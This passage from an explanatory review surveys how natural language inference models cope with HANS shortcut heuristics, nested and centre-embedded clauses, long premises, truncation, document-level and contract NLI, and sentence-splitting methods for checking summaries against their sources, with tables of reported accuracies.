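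Small differences in this table could be due to chance, because HANS scores vary greatly between training runs. For BERT base fine-tuned on MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues measured 0% on pairs where the subject and object trade places, while Chien and Kalita measured 72.9%. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an average of 9.5% for BERT on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over three runs.

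Parses raised BERT large's score on relative clauses by 16.5 points but lowered its score on clauses after verbs like "said" by almost 36. This may be because a parse shows that "shouted" belongs to "the artists", but not whether something a tourist said is true. It may even make the reported clause look more like a statement in its own right. Chien and Kalita saw the same pattern in a smaller model, MT-DNN base, which is BERT with extra training on nine language tasks. When they trained it on parses alone, its score rose from 8.2% to 34.7% on the relative clauses and fell from 25.2% to 14.6% on the reported ones.

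A more abstract representation of meaning doesn't necessarily help either. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models given only graphs of who did what to whom. On HANS, they were even more biased towards predicting entailment than models given ordinary text. The graphs for "The judge advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share most of their labels, so the models may have learned a new kind of overlap heuristic.

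Training methods designed to weaken shortcuts bring larger gains but don't solve the problem. Of the methods in *UNMASK* that preserved accuracy on entailed pairs, the best raised BERT's score on non-entailed pairs from 9.5% to 55.5% for lexical overlap, from 1.4% to 19.3% for subsequences, and from 5.3% to 34.7% for constituents. The subsequence and constituent scores are still below the 50% that guessing would give.

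### Larger models on HANS

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave HANS pairs to LLMs that had not been fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The table shows the models' accuracy on the non-entailed pairs when they answered directly and when they were prompted to reason first.

| Model | Prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Direct | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
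| GPT-4 | Reason first | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | Direct | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Gemini-Pro | Reason first | 94.6% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | Direct | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | Reason first | 74.6% | 56.8% | 41.7% |

GPT-4 no longer confused subjects with objects, but still made errors when part of the premise looked like a complete sentence. Gemini-Pro's reasoning shows how this can happen. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", it wrote that the professor had recommended the bankers and called the two statements "syntactically identical".

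Llama 2 13B's large apparent gain from reasoning came mostly from answering "entailment" less often. On the entailed subsequence pairs, its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 52.5%. Averaged over both labels, its accuracy rose from about 53% to 55%, still close to guessing.

Solved examples can also worsen performance. With three examples from MultiNLI in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered "entailment" almost every time, and its accuracy on each kind of non-entailed pair fell below 4%.

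The strongest models of 2026 seem to have no published HANS scores, so it's unclear how much they still rely on these shortcuts.

### Clauses after "realise" and "suspect"

Verbs like "realise" commit the speaker to the clause that follows, while verbs like "suspect" don't. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested whether models distinguish the two. They put simple premises after 23 expressions of each kind. The table shows how often GPT-4, ChatGPT and human annotators chose entailment for hypotheses such as "Something hit a light post".

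| Premise | Correct label | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon hit a light post. | Entailment | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| She realized that a balloon hit a light post. | Entailment | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| I suspect a balloon hit a light post. | Neutral | 97% | 57% | 0% |

GPT-4 got almost every pair with "suspect" or a similar verb wrong, because it treated the clause after the verb as a fact. It did better on another set, where the hypothesis made a word in the premise more general. It chose entailment there for 70% of the plain premises and 44% of the premises placed after verbs like "suspect", so it took some account of the verb.

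Word overlap doesn't fully explain these errors. Adding "I suspect" gives the premise two words that the hypothesis lacks, yet ChatGPT chose entailment slightly more often than for the plain premise. When asked to reason first, ChatGPT chose entailment less often after both kinds of verb, but it still didn't distinguish between the two.

The models made the same mistake on sentences without a nested clause. "Mike allegedly worked all night" leaves open whether "Mike worked all night" is true, so the pair is neutral. People labelled all such pairs neutral, but GPT-4 labelled only 38% of them neutral, and an earlier version of GPT-4 labelled 70% neutral. The difficulty therefore seems to be in identifying what the speaker vouches for, and a nested clause is only one way of expressing doubt.

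These models date from 2023, and newer ones may well have improved, but a related weakness remains in Japanese. In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored only 41.5% on pairs where the label depends on something the premise takes for granted. The cues were focus particles, which work somewhat like "only" and "even", so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would handle "suspect".

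### Who did what in an object relative

TRACE-IT, an Italian test, comes closer to isolating nesting because it targets object relatives rather than verbs of belief and doubt. An English equivalent would be the premise "The waiter that the guest thanked left early", which entails "The guest thanked the waiter" but not "The waiter thanked the guest". Both hypotheses use only words from the premise.

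Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) report results on its 566 pairs in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*. Llama 3.1 70B got 85.7% right, Llama 3.1 8B got 73%, and the Italian models ANITA-8B and Minerva-7B got 70% and 63%. Guessing would give 50%.

The pairs vary in how the two nouns of the relative clause differ and in how far apart they are. The columns marked "far" cover sentences where the nouns are farther apart.

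| The two nouns | Four models, near | Four models, far | Llama 70B, near | Llama 70B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing, then object | 81.0% | 80.4% | 89.3% | 85.7% |
| Object, then living thing | 79.9% | 75.9% | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| Same gender and number | 71.3% | 71.6% | 84.3% | 85.3% |
| Different gender | 71.3% | 70.7% | 82.4% | 81.8% |
| Different number | 68.3% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 81.8% |

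Extra distance lowered the four models' accuracy by only about 1 point on average, and Llama 70B's by about 3. Llama 70B's largest drop, 7.1 points, probably comes from only two pairs, since its scores in the top two rows are consistent with sets of 28 pairs.

The meaning of the nouns mattered more. The models did about 10 points better when only one of the nouns was a living thing. In "the letter that the girl wrote", for example, a reader can tell who did the writing from the meaning of the words alone. Differences in gender or number, which can help human readers match an Italian verb to its subject, did not consistently help the models.

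TRACE-IT doesn't also describe its events in simple sentences, so its results can't show how many of Llama 70B's errors come from nesting. Some of the model's scores may also be too high. Llama 70B got every pair right in a group taken from existing grammar tests, and Nissim and colleagues suspect it had seen similar sentences in training.

### Six levels deep

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests deeper nesting with CenterBench, a set of 360 centre-embedded sentences and 9,720 questions about them. The sentences range from one level of nesting ("The cat that the dog chased meowed") to six. The questions, such as "What did the dog do?", test comprehension and have open answers, so CenterBench doesn't measure NLI directly.

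Half the sentences describe likely events, and the other half use the same structure to describe unlikely ones, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that relies on what mailmen usually do will predict that the mailman delivered the mail, when it was the waiter.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reasoning, the models' accuracy fell from about 80% at one level to between 24% and 52% at six. However, these averages include hard questions about causes and consequences. Even at one level, with likely events, Claude answered 99% of the easy questions correctly and only 45% of the hard ones. The easy questions, about who did what, are the most relevant to NLI. Claude's results on them were:

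| Levels of nesting | Likely events | Unlikely events | Likely events, with reasoning | Unlikely events, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Claude still got four fifths of these questions right at six levels of nesting when the events were likely, but much of that probably came from guessing what usually happens. Its accuracy fell by more than half when the events were unlikely. Across all depths and question types, the median gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely events was 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek.

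World knowledge didn't always help. When asked about the consequences of someone's involvement, the models did slightly better on unlikely events (20.4%) than on likely ones (14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues think familiar events led the models to plausible but wrong answers.

Reasoning removed most of the effect of depth on the easy questions, and it raised Claude's score on hard questions about likely events at six levels from 18.0% to 58.8%. But on medium questions about unlikely events, which include counting the people or things in the sentence, it lowered Claude's score at one level from 95.0% to 82.5%. Madhusudan and colleagues found cases where a model counted correctly and then abandoned the right answer as it kept reasoning. In another case, Gemini worked through a sentence about a mailman and then rejected the unlikely event it described.

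People find these sentences hard too. In a small pilot with 24 volunteers, accuracy on likely events was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at one, two, three and four levels of nesting. Each figure comes from 18 answers, so the rise at four levels is probably noise.

Length alone is unlikely to explain the models' decline. Each level adds about four words, so a sentence with six levels has around 27 words, not many more than the average MultiNLI premise. But each level also adds another character and another event. CenterBench has no right-branching versions, so the models might have failed to track seven characters however the clauses were arranged. An NLI model would have an easier task in one respect, because it would only have to check the relation that the hypothesis mentions.

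### Complex sentences of the same length

Deep nesting is rare, so we also consider whether complicated grammar predicts errors in ordinary NLI data. Complicated sentences tend to be long, so the effects of grammar and length are hard to separate. Godbole and Jia (2022) offer some indirect evidence from SNLI in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*.

Godbole and Jia used GPT-2 to estimate how likely each hypothesis was, given its premise and label. They put the least likely hypotheses in the test set and the rest in the training set. Longer hypotheses are usually less likely, so they also made a version that compared only hypotheses of the same length.

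| How they divided SNLI | RoBERTa-large | ELECTRA-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 90.5% | 91.0% | 88.7% |
| Unlikely hypotheses in the test | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| The same, with length controlled | 79.2% | 81.6% | 84.4% |

The study measured grammatical complexity with the Yngve score, which roughly counts how many unfinished phrases a reader has to keep in mind at each word. Centre-embedded sentences score high on it. The test hypotheses were more complex than the training ones without the length control and simpler with it, yet both models did worse with the control. Complex grammar therefore can't explain why the length-controlled version was the hardest.

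Rare words explain some of the difficulty. When Godbole and Jia read the examples RoBERTa got wrong, they found several that required knowing terms like "crowd-surfing" or "lincoln logs" (a toy), and a few where a spelling mistake had changed the meaning.

This doesn't rule out an effect of nesting. The comparison is between whole sets of hypotheses, so rare words could easily hide a smaller effect of grammar. SNLI's hypotheses are also short, which leaves little room for nested clauses.

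A more direct test would use the sentences about the actor, the doctor and the reporter as premises, and pair each version with "The doctor visited the actor", which is entailed, and "The actor visited the doctor", which isn't. If a model labelled both hypotheses correctly for the right-branching premise but not for the centre-embedded one, length and vocabulary couldn't be the reason. A program could add similar hypotheses to the 50,000 matched centre-embedded and right-branching sentences that *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) describes, which were built to study LLMs' internal vectors.

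## What happens when the text is long?

Long text can cause an NLI model to make errors in three ways. In some datasets the length of a hypothesis partly predicts its label, extra words can interfere with the model's use of the relevant ones, and text beyond the model's input limit is never processed. Long texts also tend to need harder reasoning, so a drop in accuracy on them doesn't by itself show that length caused the drop.

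### Length as a clue to the label

Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median length of 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. Someone who knew only that a hypothesis was very short or very long could therefore guess its label correctly about half the time, compared with a third by chance.

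The dog example in SNLI's instructions follows the same pattern. Its entailed hypothesis has 5 tokens and its neutral one has 9, counting the full stop. Adding a reason or purpose makes neutral hypotheses longer, while some writers seem to have produced entailed ones by deleting words from the premise. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailed SNLI pairs, compared with 0.2% of the others.

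Length is a weaker clue in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres vary so much. Gururangan and colleagues didn't test whether NLI models use length itself, and a model could benefit about as much from recognising the words of a purpose clause. Researchers could check by padding an entailed hypothesis without adding information, as in "There are some animals and they are outdoors", and seeing whether the model's prediction shifts towards neutral.

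This clue can't explain errors on long premises. The writers produced one hypothesis per label for each premise, so long premises have about the same mix of labels as short ones.

### Adding twenty words to the premise

The length test by Naik and colleagues adds "and true is true" five times to each premise, for a total of 20 extra words. This nearly doubles the length of the average MultiNLI premise but leaves it far below any model's input limit. The table shows the results for the matched genres. The last two columns give the share of each model's errors in which it answered neutral.

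| Model | Original accuracy | Padded premise | False neutrals among errors, original | False neutrals among errors, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's stacked BiLSTM | 74.2% | 48.2% | 33.2% | 46.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' ensemble | 73.7% | 63.7% | 32.9% | 65.8% |
| RiverCorners | 71.3% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 74.2% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 58.7% | 34.7% | 43.5% |
| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2% | 49.7% | 38.5% | 75.9% |
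| Bag of words | 63.5% | 48.0% | 33.9% | 54.7% |

The first model, Nie and Bansal's, kept only 36% of its above-chance performance, and the second kept 75%. Naik and colleagues suggest that the second model's attention mechanism helps it focus on the relevant words. The second model's false neutrals rose from about 9 to 24 per 100 pairs while its other errors became rarer, so the extra false neutrals account for its whole drop. Nie and Bansal's model also made more errors of other kinds.

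Human agreement on the padded pairs was 85%, so a change of meaning can't explain a drop of 26 points. But the test doesn't measure length alone, because the padding, like the phrase in the negation test, also makes the two texts look less alike. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" shares four of its seven words with the hypothesis "Two dogs are running", but only four of 27 after the padding. These models compare one vector per text, so the padding moves the premise's vector away from the hypothesis's, and a model that relies on similarity will predict neutral more often.

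The word overlap test supports this explanation. Its four extra words in the hypothesis lowered the six models' scores by 17.2 points on average, almost as much as the 17.7-point drop from adding 20 words to the premise. If length were the main problem, the longer padding should have done much more harm. A cleaner test of length would repeat the premise ("Two dogs are running through a field, and two dogs are running through a field"), which doubles the length but adds almost no new words.

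Retraining on an added phrase gives little protection. The BiLSTM learned to ignore only the phrase in its training data. After the same retraining, Nie and Bansal's model scored only 49.3% even on the phrase it had trained on, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 74.2% to 66.6%. Naik and colleagues tested retraining only with the negation phrase in the hypothesis, so the effect of retraining on padded premises is unknown.

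These models all predate BERT, and the closest evidence on newer ones comes from arithmetic. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added increasing amounts of irrelevant sentences or unneeded background to school maths problems. GPT-4o-mini eventually fell below 80% of its original accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still performed well. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs with over 90% accuracy did not do systematically worse when they had more than three premises to combine, though these arguments were all short. Strong LLMs may therefore handle twenty empty words easily, but neither study tests NLI labels on long documents.

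### Text that never reaches the model

A classifier with a 512-token limit can process roughly 390 English words, including the hypothesis. When a pair is longer, the software usually cuts off the end of the premise. Suppose the premise is a page about a farm that first mentions dogs in its ninth sentence, and the limit falls after the eighth. The classifier then has to judge "There are dogs in the field" from a description of a barn and a pond. The correct label for this shortened text is neutral, which is wrong for the whole page.

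Truncation is especially a problem in NLI because neutral is also the correct label when the full document neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis. A user who gets a confident "neutral" can't tell whether the evidence is missing from the whole document or only from the part left after truncation.

Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, a classifier that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and accepts 512 tokens by default. They hid each of 177 short texts at a chosen point in a long document of irrelevant sentences, then asked about things like the short text's sentiment or urgency. When the short text lay beyond the limit, Laya got 26.4% right, about the same as guessing (27.0%).

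Laya's confidence averaged 0.57 whether or not the relevant text had reached the model, so users could not rely on it to detect missing evidence. A version that Khan and T had trained on long documents was worse. If a user accepted only its answers with at least 0.9 confidence, 59% of the answers given after relevant text was cut would still pass, and 65% of those would be wrong. The software reports when it has shortened a text, but it does so even when the missing part was irrelevant.

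The documents are artificial and the questions aren't NLI, so the exact figures won't apply to NLI models. The same mechanism should still affect them, because no classifier can use words that are missing from its input.

### NLI on whole documents

Three datasets, DocNLI, ContractNLI and ConTRoL, test NLI on longer texts. According to *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the average premise has 530 tokens in DocNLI and about 2,400 in ContractNLI, compared with 28 in MultiNLI and 80 in ANLI. Premises in ConTRoL average 452 words.

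The steepest reported drop in accuracy as text gets longer is on ConTRoL, a dataset that Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Natural Language Inference in Context*. They built it from 8,325 exam questions, including ones for police recruits and medical students. BART, a relative of BERT, got about 65% right when the premise had fewer than 500 words and only 40% when it had more than 3,000. Well-educated people averaged 87% on a sample of the questions.

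But BART received only the first 512 tokens, about an eighth of a 3,000-word premise, so truncation could explain much of the decline. Given only the hypothesis, BART scored 43% over the whole test set, slightly better than its result on the longest texts. The longer questions probably also need harder reasoning. BART scored 75% on questions that require working out what a word refers to and 43% on those that require combining information from several paragraphs.

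*DocNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021) converts question-answering and summarisation data, along with ANLI, into pairs labelled "entail" or "not entail". Only about 12% of the test pairs are entailed, so the paper uses the F1 score for entailment, where guessing gives 19.9%. A large RoBERTa model limited to 512 tokens scored 61.2%. Longformer, a model designed for long texts, scored 44.4% with a limit of about 1,300 tokens.

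This doesn't mean that reading more text hurts, since the Longformer's score generally improved when Yin and colleagues let it read more tokens. It was also the smaller "base" version, and they lacked the computing power to tune it properly. Many of the documents are news articles, which tend to put the main facts first, so cutting off the end may do little harm.

Longer hypotheses were harder in DocNLI too. A hypothesis is entailed only if everything in it follows from the premise, so each added claim can change the label. This could apply to the five-sentence German review about the lost parcel and the broken bottle, where Pielka and colleagues blamed the number of clauses.

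To study the effect of premise length, Schuster and colleagues trained a T5 model on five sentence-pair datasets and tested it on DocNLI pairs whose hypotheses had at most 20 tokens. The model did well even on premises much longer than those it had trained on, but its score fell sharply above about 400 tokens, as premises approached the model's 512-token input limit. This suggests that truncation, rather than length itself, caused the drop. However, most of DocNLI's short premises come from Wikipedia and most of its long ones from news, so a change of topic and style could explain part of it.

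### Contracts

Contracts are a harder case because the relevant clause can be anywhere. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) pairs 607 non-disclosure agreements with 17 hypotheses, such as the claim that some obligations continue after the agreement ends. The longest agreement in the training data has 11,503 tokens, and 86% of the agreements exceed BERT's limit.

Koreeda and Manning handled the limit by splitting each contract into overlapping windows, so that every clause appears whole in at least one window with some text around it. Their model labels each window and estimates which clauses contain evidence, and windows with more evidence count for more in the final answer. A large BERT used this way reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for always choosing the most common label for each hypothesis.

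The model did much worse on contradictions than on entailment, with F1 scores of 0.36 and 0.83. Contradictions are harder to learn because they are rare in the data, but part of the problem is also finding the right clause. When Koreeda and Manning left out the neutral pairs and gave a BERT model only the clauses that annotators had marked as evidence, its F1 score for contradictions rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

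Exceptions cause particular trouble. An agreement may forbid sharing information with anyone and then, pages later, allow sharing it with employees. In pairs with such a distant exception, the model's accuracy on the less common label was 0%, compared with 72% in pairs without one. The 0% probably comes from only a handful of pairs, but exceptions are difficult even when they aren't distant. When the exception was in the same clause, accuracy on the less common label fell from 77% to 40%.

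*LegalBench* (2023) tests LLMs on short excerpts from these contracts, so high scores don't show that a model can find the right clause in a full agreement.

### Larger windows

The obvious way to avoid truncation is to use a model that accepts more text. ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, was designed to accept up to 8,192 tokens, enough for most of the agreements in ContractNLI. *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding* (2026) compares a new Polish model with the same limit to two popular models limited to 512 tokens. The new model did clearly better on four datasets of long texts and about the same on most datasets of short texts.

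Two models with equally large context windows can perform very differently. In *Polish ModernBERT*, Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026) tested models on four long-text tasks, one of which asks whether statements are consistent with the plot summary of a book. Across the four tasks, their smaller model averaged 77.2, while an older design of the same size with the same 8,192-token limit averaged 67.5. The gap on the plot summaries alone could be larger or smaller.

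Khan and T's results help explain why a higher token limit isn't enough. Laya got 60% right when the relevant text came first, but only 38% when 100 tokens of office notices preceded it, although the whole input still fit within the limit. Raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved Laya's overall accuracy by only 6.2 points. The version trained on long documents gained 21.6 points from the same change.

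That training worked best when the filler in the test resembled the filler in the training data. When the evidence was visible, it added 27.6 points overall, 13.2 points with unfamiliar encyclopedia sentences as filler, and nothing when the filler came from Laya's other tasks. The last case is probably the closest to NLI on a real document, where irrelevant sentences are often about the same subject as the relevant one.

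### Splitting the document

Another remedy is to keep the sentence-pair classifier and split the premise into sentences. The classifier scores each sentence against the hypothesis, and the program keeps the highest score for each label. In the version by Schuster and colleagues, the answer is the label with the highest score if some sentence scores above 0.5 for entailment or contradiction, and neutral otherwise.

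Here is an invented example for the farm page and the hypothesis "There are dogs in the field".

| Sentence of the page | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The barn dates from 1890. | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| No animals are allowed in the house. | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Two dogs are running through the field. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Neutral has the highest single score (0.98) because most of the page is irrelevant to the hypothesis. Choosing the label with the highest score would give neutral for almost any long document. The answer should therefore depend on the strongest evidence for or against the hypothesis, which here is the entailment score of 0.97.

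On DocNLI pairs with a short hypothesis and a premise of more than 512 tokens, this method raised the model's F1 score from 0.21 to 0.41. Part of the gain comes from restoring the text that truncation had removed, and part may come from giving the classifier single sentences, which are closer to its training data.

The classifier's scores are also good for finding the relevant sentence. On ContractNLI, annotators had marked the top-ranked clause as evidence in 61% of cases, compared with less than 1% for a randomly chosen clause. Ranking clauses by their similarity to the hypothesis worked less well. A sentence like "We discuss later whether there are dogs in the field" is very similar to the hypothesis that there are dogs in the field, but provides no evidence for it.

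Splitting a short document into sentences takes more computing time than classifying it whole, because the classifier runs once per sentence. For very long documents, splitting can take less time, because the computation grows in proportion to the number of sentences rather than the square of the document's length.

### When the evidence is in several sentences

Taking the highest sentence score fails when no single sentence contains enough evidence. If the farm page reads "Anna has two dogs. They are running through the field", neither sentence alone shows that there are dogs in the field.

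ConTRoL has harder cases. In one of its puzzles, ten new television shows appear: five sitcoms, three dramas and two news shows. By January only seven are left, including all five sitcoms. Only two of the other five shows survived, so at least one drama was cancelled. A classifier would need all of these sentences together to work that out.

(Even the official labels can go wrong on such puzzles. For the same text, ConTRoL lists "no drama remained" as a contradiction, but the two survivors could both be news shows, so it should be neutral.)

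Koreeda and Manning found that the evidence was in separate parts of the contract in 28% of pairs. Often one of the clauses is enough to guess the label, so splitting won't fail on all of these pairs. Splitting is riskier when an exception is far from the general rule, because the rule alone gives a high score for the wrong label.

Schuster and colleagues tried to fix this with a second step. They take the sentences with the highest entailment scores and those with the highest contradiction scores, join them into one short premise, and run the classifier again. On ContractNLI, with no training on contracts, this raised the average F1 score from 0.415 to 0.511 with one sentence of each kind and to 0.528 with five. The second step can only help if the first step finds the right sentences. For example, "Anna has two dogs" might score as neutral and be left out of the short premise.

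### How false alarms add up

The other weakness is that every extra sentence is another chance for a mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports a contradiction for a fraction f of irrelevant sentences, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false contradiction in a document of n sentences is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of sentences and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one sentence in a 100-sentence document is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one flagged sentence is enough to flag the document, the classifier would wrongly flag most documents of this length.

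| Sentences or clauses | False alarm if f is 1% | False alarm if f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 33 | 28% | 3% |
| 78 (the average in ContractNLI) | 54% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

The classifier's mistakes on different sentences aren't independent. If a word in the hypothesis makes it predict contradiction, it may do so for many sentences in one document and none in another. False contradictions then affect fewer documents than the formula predicts. A strong entailment score elsewhere in the document can also override a false contradiction. The risk is therefore greatest when the correct answer is neutral, because there is no real evidence to override the error.

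Raising the threshold from 0.5 to, say, 0.95 would reduce false alarms but miss some real contradictions. To choose a good threshold, a developer needs to test on whole documents of realistic length, because accuracy on sentence pairs doesn't show how many false alarms a long document will produce.

Developers can also use the scores to rank sentences for a person to check, which avoids setting a threshold. Schuster and colleagues changed one fact in English Wikipedia articles and compared each article with versions translated from ten other languages. The altered sentence ranked first 68% of the time, compared with 17% for a random order. On unaltered articles, the method found that the French page on *Dracula* gave a different nationality for Bram Stoker than the others did. For Big Ben, the top result was probably just a bad translation from Chinese.

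### Checking generated text against its source

Splitting matters most in practice when people use NLI to check machine-written text. The source document is the premise and the generated summary is the hypothesis. If the source doesn't entail the summary, the summary may contain an invented or distorted fact.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example with four source sentences and three summary sentences. When they gave the classifier both texts whole, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the source supports the third summary sentence. They then ran it on all twelve sentence pairs and got these entailment scores:

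| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The average of the highest scores is 0.67, and the 0.04 shows which sentence to check. The average has a drawback for longer summaries, since one with nine well-supported sentences and one invented sentence would still score about 0.9. Schuster and colleagues got slightly better results overall by using the lowest sentence score instead.

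Laban and colleagues tested the method on six collections of news summaries. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 61.3% when given whole documents. The sentence-by-sentence method scored 72.1%, but it used a different classifier. The next table compares ways of splitting the text while keeping the classifier the same. VitaminC is a fact-checking dataset in which small edits to the evidence can reverse the label.

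| Source split into | Summary split into | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | Not split | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Not split | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Blocks of two sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Single sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting both texts into sentences improved the first classifier by almost 14 points but did not improve the second, which did best with the source left whole. The benefit of splitting therefore depends heavily on how the classifier was trained, and better training data can improve a model as much as splitting does. These sources are also fairly short, averaging about 680 tokens, so truncation removes much less than it would from a contract.

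Laban and colleagues also tried to make the method less sensitive to a single extreme score. For each summary sentence, they counted how many source sentences fell into each of 50 score ranges, instead of using only the highest score, and trained a small network to turn the counts into one score. This raised the second classifier's result from 72.1% to 74.4%.

Finding the evidence becomes a problem again when sources are much longer. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six automatic checkers, including two versions of SummaC, on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and research papers. For each summary sentence, a program finds the most similar source sentences and adds a few surrounding sentences to each. The checker scores the summary sentence against each of these passages, and the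 highest score is used.

Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the summaries without changing their meaning, for example by simplifying them or replacing a statement with an equivalent one containing a negation. A good checker should give both versions the same score, but the scores of all six checkers changed to some extent. SummaC's scores changed moderately, mostly when the rewording shortened the summary or added a negation. Stable scores don't show that a checker is accurate, because one that gave every summary the same score would also pass this test.

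The checkers were less reliable on summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source. A typical example is a sentence that sums up a whole chapter, because the evidence for it may be spread over dozens of passages that each support only part of it. Adding context around each passage usually helped, but not equally for stories, judgments and papers. A current LLM could read many of these sources whole and avoid the search, but there seem to be no published results on how the NLI accuracy of the strongest 2026 models changes with premise length.
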